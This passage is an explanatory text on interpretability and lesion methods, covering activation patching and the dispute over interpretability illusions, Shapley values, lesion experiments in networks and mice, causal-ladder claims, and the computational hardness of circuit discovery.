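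Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings followed the models' ability much more closely as training went on. They were inclined to take this as support for linear representation but said they couldn't justify it formally, partly because linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

A linear mapping can also give a misleading result. Researchers often find one with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the network's output follow the algorithm. If h is the activity on the base input, s is the activity on the source input and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activity is

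h′ = h + (s · v − h · v)v.

Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a patch can work through units that normally contribute nothing. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number x from its input to its output through three hidden units.

| Hidden unit | Activity | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
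| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 also holds it but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because its activity is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and we want the network to behave as if it were 5. Patching unit 3 does this, but so does patching along the direction midway between units 1 and 2. The second patch changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It uses the difference in unit 1's activity between the two inputs to activate unit 2. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that units 1 and 2 normally carry the number.

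Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. To complete a sentence about Mary and John, the model uses a signal for the repeated name's position. The researchers trained one direction for this signal in a layer of 3,072 units that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the wrong name.

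| What they patched | Fall in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the layer | 47% | 4% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 14% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers can read | 128% | 63% |

Patching the learned direction in the layer removed nearly half of the model's average preference for the right name, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. The layer passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on later parts of the model. When the researchers took those dimensions out of the direction, most of the patch's effect disappeared. A similar test in the residual stream made little difference, and they concluded that the direction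 there does carry the signal.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues called the result in the layer an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected that term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regarded the effect as a fact about how networks represent information.

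Their main objection was that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that are obviously genuine. In the three-unit network, they removed the part of unit 3's direction that can't affect the output. Patching along what remained changed the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so even unit 3 would count as an illusion. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspect direction. If we first rescale what remains of each direction to length 1, both patches give 5. So in this small network, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling.

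Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because a patch that changes only 4% of answers seemed to them to have failed to find any relevant structure. They noted that the fall in margin can look large when hardly anything has changed. If a patch reduces the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the margin falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a consistent fall of nearly half is important for a single part, since three such parts together could change the answer.

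The two teams agree on more than their terms suggest, and mainly dispute what a successful patch means. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results. Patching in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, while patching in the layer changed 4%. They also concluded that the layer carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

In the three-unit network, patching along each of three perpendicular directions has these effects when we replace an input of 1 with 5:

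| Direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Midway between units 1 and 2 | +4 |
| Unit 1 minus unit 2 | −4 |
| Unit 3 | +4 |
| All three together | +4 |

Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x as x − x + x. In their view, the network copies the number in two ways, and the first two directions normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility for GPT-2 but thought it unlikely. They argued that every layer between two parts that exchange a signal should contain such a pair of directions, even a layer that has nothing to do with the task. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This seems a good reason not to conclude that the layer has a learned role, whatever we call the effect.

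In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved more generally that when researchers divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If patching one part has a larger effect than patching the whole, patching the rest must push the output the other way. This happened in GPT-2's residual stream, where patching the learned direction reduced the margin by 141% and patching the whole stream reduced it by 124%.

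Such excesses are common. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state, which some researchers took as a sign that the method had isolated the right variable more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding directions for larger effects. When they trained directions to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They also found that the usual objective can produce an effect where patching the whole state has no statistically significant effect, much as in the layer that Makelov and colleagues studied.

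### Whether simplicity can decide

Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers could settle on one circuit or algorithm by choosing the simplest that fits, as scientists often do with explanations. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not leave only one. They also ask why researchers should reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one just because it needs one more unit.

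Simplicity also depends on which operations we count as basic. "A or B, but not both" takes four operations if we allow only "and", "or" and "not", while "A and not B, or B and not A" takes five. If "and not" counts as a single operation, each takes three. Even if we allow only "and", "or" and "not", the simpler formula is wrong for the sum network, which computes the five-operation one.

Training doesn't necessarily produce the simplest mechanism either. GPT-2 has backup name mover heads, which the smallest circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John would probably leave out. An account based on that circuit would be simpler, but it would predict less accurately what happens when the main heads fail.

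The same difficulty affects mappings. A researcher could prefer simple mappings and accept a more complicated one only if it is much more accurate, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies added complexity. Researchers who used probes argued about a similar trade-off for years without settling it.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

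Researchers rarely say that they expect only one explanation for a behaviour, but Méloux and colleagues list several papers that refer to "the circuit" for one. Méloux and colleagues also describe two responses to finding more than one explanation.

For a pragmatist, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which refer to different quantities but predict the same orbit, and they use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues read the reply by Wu and colleagues as partly pragmatist, because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful even if the network normally produces that output in another way.

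A realist wants to know which algorithm the network actually runs. On this view, two incompatible accounts of the same units can't both be right, so if both pass the same test, the test is too weak to distinguish them.

Researchers can edit a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and Makelov and colleagues traced this to dormant pathways. The edit is a success for a pragmatist who only wants a different answer, but a realist would be wrong to conclude from it that the edited layer stored the fact.

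But pragmatists can't ignore the mechanism completely, because they usually want control to extend beyond the cases they have tested. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that editing one fact often fails to change others that logically depend on it. Similarly, either explanation works for either of the two exclusive-or networks as long as the inputs are only ever 0 and 1, but using values in between requires the right explanation for each network.

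Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose claiming only what all the remaining explanations have in common. If changing some activity makes a model refuse harmful requests, they would accept this as evidence that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism or that the change will still work against new ways to bypass the model's safeguards.

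On their account, what researchers can identify depends on what they can vary. For example, researchers can't separate a text's sentiment from its topic if the two always change together in the data, or deceiving from discussing deception if every example combines them.

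## Evidence that narrows the choice

Removing parts in combination can reveal backups that single removals miss, but it produces a lot of results. Even ten parts have 1,024 combinations.

### Shapley values

The usual way to summarise these results comes from game theory. Suppose a researcher starts with every part removed and puts the parts back one at a time. A part's marginal contribution is the change in performance when it goes back in, which depends on the parts already there. Its Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, define it for part i as

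γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of parts and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of parts that come before i in an order, and v(S) is the system's performance when only those parts are intact.

The table applies this to the two-part designs described earlier.

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with only A | 1 | 0 |
| Performance with only B | 1 | 0 |
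| Performance with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from adding A first | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from adding A second | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

When either part is enough, removing A alone makes it look irrelevant, and its Shapley value corrects this. But the Shapley values are the same in both designs, so the first three rows are needed to show how A and B work together. A researcher can also calculate an interaction by subtracting what A and B each contribute alone from what they contribute together. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when either part is enough, which indicates redundancy, and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 when both are needed, which indicates synergy.

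None of these numbers shows what A or B computes, and a Shapley value can be zero even for a part that does something essential. The difference network that computes exclusive-or has an "A or B" unit and an "A and B" unit. We can score it by how many of the four possible inputs it gets right:

| Hidden units present | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| "A or B" only | 3 |
| "A and B" only | 1 |
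| Neither | 2 |

Adding the "A and B" unit first loses one correct answer, and adding it second gains one, so its Shapley value is 0, even though the network can't get every answer right without it. The "A or B" unit has a value of 2. In the sum network, each unit has a value of 1.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network of 19 neurons that played *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary algorithm had developed its wiring and weights. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 1,652 for humans and 148 for random moves. They removed each neuron and each connection individually, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons, because 19 neurons have about 10¹⁷ possible orders.

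Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. Yet removing the whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did little harm.

Neuron 0 represents the choice of "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that the network outputs "no action" too often and its score collapses. If the input from −4 is also missing, neuron 0 stays quiet and the network plays normally. This is a small version of the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first.

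In simplified form, with 1 for normal play and 0 for failure, the results look like this:

| Connections present | Performance |
|---|---|
| Loop and input from −4 | 1 |
| Loop only | 1 |
| Input from −4 only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Here the loop has a Shapley value of ½ and the input has a value of −½, because adding the input to a network without the loop stops the network from playing. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the real network, where the input's value was strongly negative although removing the input alone had made almost no difference.

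They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to reduce the score most, which seemed to confirm the ranking from single lesions. But the changes in correlation had no such relationship with the Shapley values. The two measurements that agreed came from the same single lesions, so they shared the same limitation.

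The single-lesion and Shapley rankings partly measure different things, although Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion results biased. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, even though removing it alone from the intact network had little effect. The Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over random orders of restoring the 19 neurons, so any number of the other 18 is equally likely to be present when the neuron is restored. Its contribution to an otherwise intact network therefore gets only 1/19 of the weight, and on average half of the other neurons are missing. The single removal is the better measure of what happens if neuron 0 alone fails.

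Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to help decide where to look, but they worked out the mechanism by recording neurons and following the wiring. They say that a Shapley value does not show what a part computes.

### Putting parts back

Researchers can restore single parts to a damaged system as well as remove them from an intact one. Doing both can reveal some of what testing combinations of parts would, and it takes far fewer tests. In a language model, activation patching can do both. Denoising patches a part's original activity into a run on an altered input, and noising patches its activity from the altered input into a run on the original.

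*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs every input. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs make separate contributions that add up. The paper proves that noising can find complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising can find complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates.

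| | Remove one part from the intact system | Restore one part after removing all |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed (AND) | Behaviour fails | Nothing changes |
| Either part enough (OR) | Nothing changes | Behaviour returns |
| Contributions add up (ADDER) | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour partly returns |

Testing 1,000 candidate parts this way takes about 2,000 tests, but it can miss more complicated arrangements. If a behaviour needs any two of three parts, removing one changes nothing, and neither does restoring one after removing all three, so both tests would make all three look irrelevant. Conditional co-ablation, which measures each part again after removing the main parts, could find the other two if the researcher already knew one.

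### Combinations in larger systems

Each of the 32 layers in the language model Mixtral 8x7B contains eight subnetworks called experts, and a router decides which of them process each piece of text. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to estimate how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities.

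One expert in the first layer mattered for every task. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, but removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. In layers 6 to 31, the experts that contributed to one kind of arithmetic also tended to contribute to the others, but not to languages or capitals.

The researchers then used the arithmetic rankings to choose which experts to remove while the model solved school mathematics problems, on which it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The rankings therefore generalised to harder problems, which is good evidence that the high-ranked experts are causally relevant to arithmetic. These results don't show whether any of those experts adds numbers,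 keeps track of digits or recognises that the text contains a sum.

The result of this kind of analysis also depends on which parts the researcher includes. Suppose a behaviour needs 100 parts, plus any one of three interchangeable ones. If the researcher removes only those three, each has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the analysis covers all 103 parts, adding them in random order, an interchangeable part makes a difference only when all 100 necessary parts come before it and the other two come after it. This happens in about one order in 530,000, so its value estimated from a sample of 1,000 orders would almost certainly be zero.

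Researchers can't choose which combinations of brain regions are damaged in patients. In the 2016 stroke study, Zavaglia and colleagues divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations of damaged and intact regions per side. They had only 77 patients with damage on the left and 72 with damage on the right, so they trained a model to predict a score for every combination. Strokes follow the arteries, and Nave and colleagues point out that slow-growing tumours tend to grow in the front of the temporal lobe, the insula and the prefrontal cortex, so the missing combinations aren't random. The Shapley values therefore rely on the model's predictions for patterns of damage that few patients have.

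### Competing predictions about a planned movement

Researchers can often learn more from a few removals if they choose ones whose results the competing explanations predict differently. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues did this with mice that had to remember for a few seconds which way to move. During the delay, the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement.

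Hu and colleagues describe three possible explanations. The table shows what each would most simply predict if researchers briefly silenced one side.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One side maintains the plan by itself | Silencing that side destroys the plan |
| Each side keeps its own copy | The silenced side loses its copy and the other side keeps its own |
| The two sides depend on each other | Silencing either side destroys the plan on both |

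According to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), researchers used a laser to silence an area on one side of the brain in mice. When they let it resume, its activity quickly returned to the level it would have reached without the interruption, and the mice moved the right way. When they silenced both sides, activity recovered poorly and the mice performed poorly. When they disconnected the two sides and silenced one, the silenced side didn't recover, although the other was undisturbed.

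The results fit a combination of the explanations, in which each side can maintain the plan and a connection lets an intact side restore the other. Silencing only one side would have been much less informative, because the silenced side might have recovered by itself.

Existing models predicted that the recovering activity would resume from where it had stopped and lag behind for the rest of the delay, but it caught up. However, the theorist Shaul Druckmann said that all of the existing models worked once the team had rewritten them with two connected modules that could each keep the plan going. The experiments therefore helped to establish how the two sides work together, but not how the neurons on either side keep the plan going.

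The arrangement also varies between mice, which an average over all of them would hide. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both sides at once while silencing one of them. In some mice, each side kept its information while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side erased the information on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. The mice had been feeling an object with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side of the brain. When the researchers trained other mice with the object on the left, the asymmetry reversed.

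The two sides also depend on the thalamus. *Light Up the Brain*, a review, describes an experiment in which silencing the thalamus during the delay almost completely stopped activity in the same motor area. Silencing the motor area also strongly reduced activity in the thalamus. The thalamus may help store the plan, or it may only provide the excitation the cortex needs, much as the capacitor in Gregory's radio keeps the supply voltage steady.

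### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues use the mouse experiments to illustrate one of five principles for working out mechanisms. They also start from the general warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. Their principles are:

1. Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. The mechanism may lie in single neurons, in circuits or in patterns across many neurons.
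2. Distinguish information that a system contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role, which means the operation that a part performs.
4. Distinguish the roles of individual parts from the way those roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and use it to reconsider the original choice of part.

The choice of part matters because a pattern at one level can be hard to see at another. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for the task.

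The third principle addresses the gap in most ablation studies. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation they think a part performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should and should not change.

Suppose that ablating an attention head makes a model less likely to finish the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The head might copy whichever name it attends to, or it might raise the scores of all names in the sentence equally.

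| Test | Head copies the name it attends to | Head raises all names equally |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" after ablation | Falls | Falls |
| Margin between "Mary" and "John" after ablation | Shrinks | Stays the same |
| Effect of making the head attend to "John" | "John" becomes more likely | None |

The first row shows only that the head is causally relevant, while the other two help to identify its role. Measuring the effect at several doses, as in the study of true and false statements, allows more precise predictions. But other explanations may fit all three rows. For example, the head might copy only names, or any word. To find out which, the researcher would have to test it on a sentence where it attends to something other than a name.

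### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often called the causal ladder. It has three rungs:

- Association: does some activity h go together with a behaviour y? A probe can establish that p(y | h) differs from p(y).
- Intervention: does changing the activity change the behaviour? This concerns p(y | do(h = h′)), the probability of the behaviour when a researcher sets the activity to h′.
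- Counterfactual: on this particular input, would the behaviour have been different if the activity had been h′?

Evidence for a weaker claim about what a part does is not enough to justify a stronger one. If activity in some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could influence both the activity and the refusal.

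The average effect of an intervention doesn't determine the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests, and changing some activity raises that to 60. The change might have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals and left the rest alone, or it might have turned all 60 compliant answers into refusals and the 40 refusals into compliant answers. The average effect is the same, but the probability that the change would have prevented a given harmful answer is one in three in the first case and 100% in the second.

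A researcher can settle this in a network by running each request with and without the change, holding any randomness fixed. Nobody can observe a stroke patient both with and without the stroke. Even in a network, a question such as "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" is harder to answer, because the researcher would need to know which change in activity produces that recognition and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without examples in which the relevant concept changes in a controlled way.

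They compare the claims researchers would like to make with what common methods support:

| Method | Claim researchers would like to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | The features can reconstruct the network's activity on the training data |
| Written description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
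| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the inputs tested |

Moving up the ladder doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up never will, even though picking one up is an intervention.

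### Replacing a part with its description

If researchers think they know what a part computes, they can write a rule that computes it and replace the part with that rule. This is a stricter test than ablation, because the rest of the network has to work with the rule's output.

In the difference network, replacing the "A or B" unit with the rule "A or B" leaves all four answers unchanged. Replacing it with the rule "A" makes the network fail when only B is on. A researcher who had labelled the unit "A" after recording it only while B was off would discover the mistake this way.

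The score needs a comparison with ablation. If a network is 90% accurate normally, 60% accurate without the part and 87% accurate with the rule, the rule recovers

(87 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 90%

of what the part contributes. If ablating the part doesn't reduce accuracy at all, even a meaningless rule might pass. To test a rule for a backup part, the researcher should therefore remove the main parts first.

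A successful replacement shows that the rule is good enough on the inputs tested, but the part may work differently. The difference network's real "A or B" unit is active when A + B exceeds 0.5. A rule that checks whether either input exceeds 0.5 gives the same result for every combination of 0 and 1. But when both inputs are 0.4, the real unit is active and the rule is not, so the network with the rule in place returns 0 instead of 1. The test also can't reveal mistakes in our account of the rest of the network, because it changes only one part.

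### Comparing training runs

Training the same kind of network again from different random starting weights shows which findings depend on one particular network. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the algorithms carried out by circuits stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the components involved changed. In such cases, a claim about the algorithm, such as "the model copies the name that appears only once", may be reliable even though "head 9 in layer 9 copies it" applies to only one model.

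Researchers can also retrain the tool they use to examine a network. In a 2026 study that Hu and colleagues cite, separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features that occupied much the same subspaces. Suppose one autoencoder finds features that point north and east, and another finds features that point north-east and north-west. The two pairs have no direction in common, but they span the same plane. A claim about the plane would then be more reliable than a claim about any one feature.

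Agreement between training runs can be misleading because every run may share the same bias, just as the layout of the arteries biases every sample of stroke patients. Researchers therefore also need null models, such as networks with random weights. Disagreement is hard to interpret too. One run might produce the difference network and another the sum network, and a different explanation would then be correct for each.

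### The limits of searching

Each additional part doubles the number of possible combinations. Eight brain regions have 256 combinations, 19 neurons have 524,288, and Mixtral's 256 experts have about 10⁷⁷. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that for many versions of the problem, no method is likely to find the right circuit in every case without trying all the combinations.

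Many questions about circuits have been shown to be NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks that also form part of every standard transformer. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can answer these questions in every case within a time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube.

| Question about a network's response to given inputs | Difficulty in the worst case |
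|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Easy |
| Which circuit works by itself and contains at least one known neuron that it can't lose? | Easy |
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that works by itself? | Hard |
| Is there a set of neurons of at most a given size whose ablation changes the output? | Hard |
| Is there a set of neurons of at most a given size that overlaps every working circuit? | Hard |

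The first question in the table is only about selectivity, which is the weakest evidence of what a neuron does. Most of the questions about cause are much harder to answer. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty in general, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximate answer. Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is harder still than finding one that works on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail outside it.

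The second question is easy to answer because it requires only a working circuit with at least one neuron that the circuit needs. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and removing them all changes its output. If a researcher removes them one by one in any order, the output must change at some step. The neurons left just before that step form a working circuit, and the next neuron removed is one that this circuit needs. The researcher can find such a step in about ten tests by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. But the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which discard one component at a time if removing it has little effect, are better suited to finding circuits like this than to finding the smallest ones.

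These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out fast methods for the networks that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes such methods possible, but they think the evidence so far suggests they don't. For the hard questions about a single input, researchers might be able to use existing software for similar logical problems, which often works well in practice even though those problems are just as hard in the worst case.

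Researchers could also test every combination of parts within a small group, chosen using Shapley values or co-ablation. Adolfi and colleagues proved that checking whether a network can withstand the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group is manageable if the group is small. Twenty parts have 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can test if each run is quick. The results would show exactly how those twenty parts work together on the inputs tested while the rest of the network is intact, but would miss any backup outside the group.
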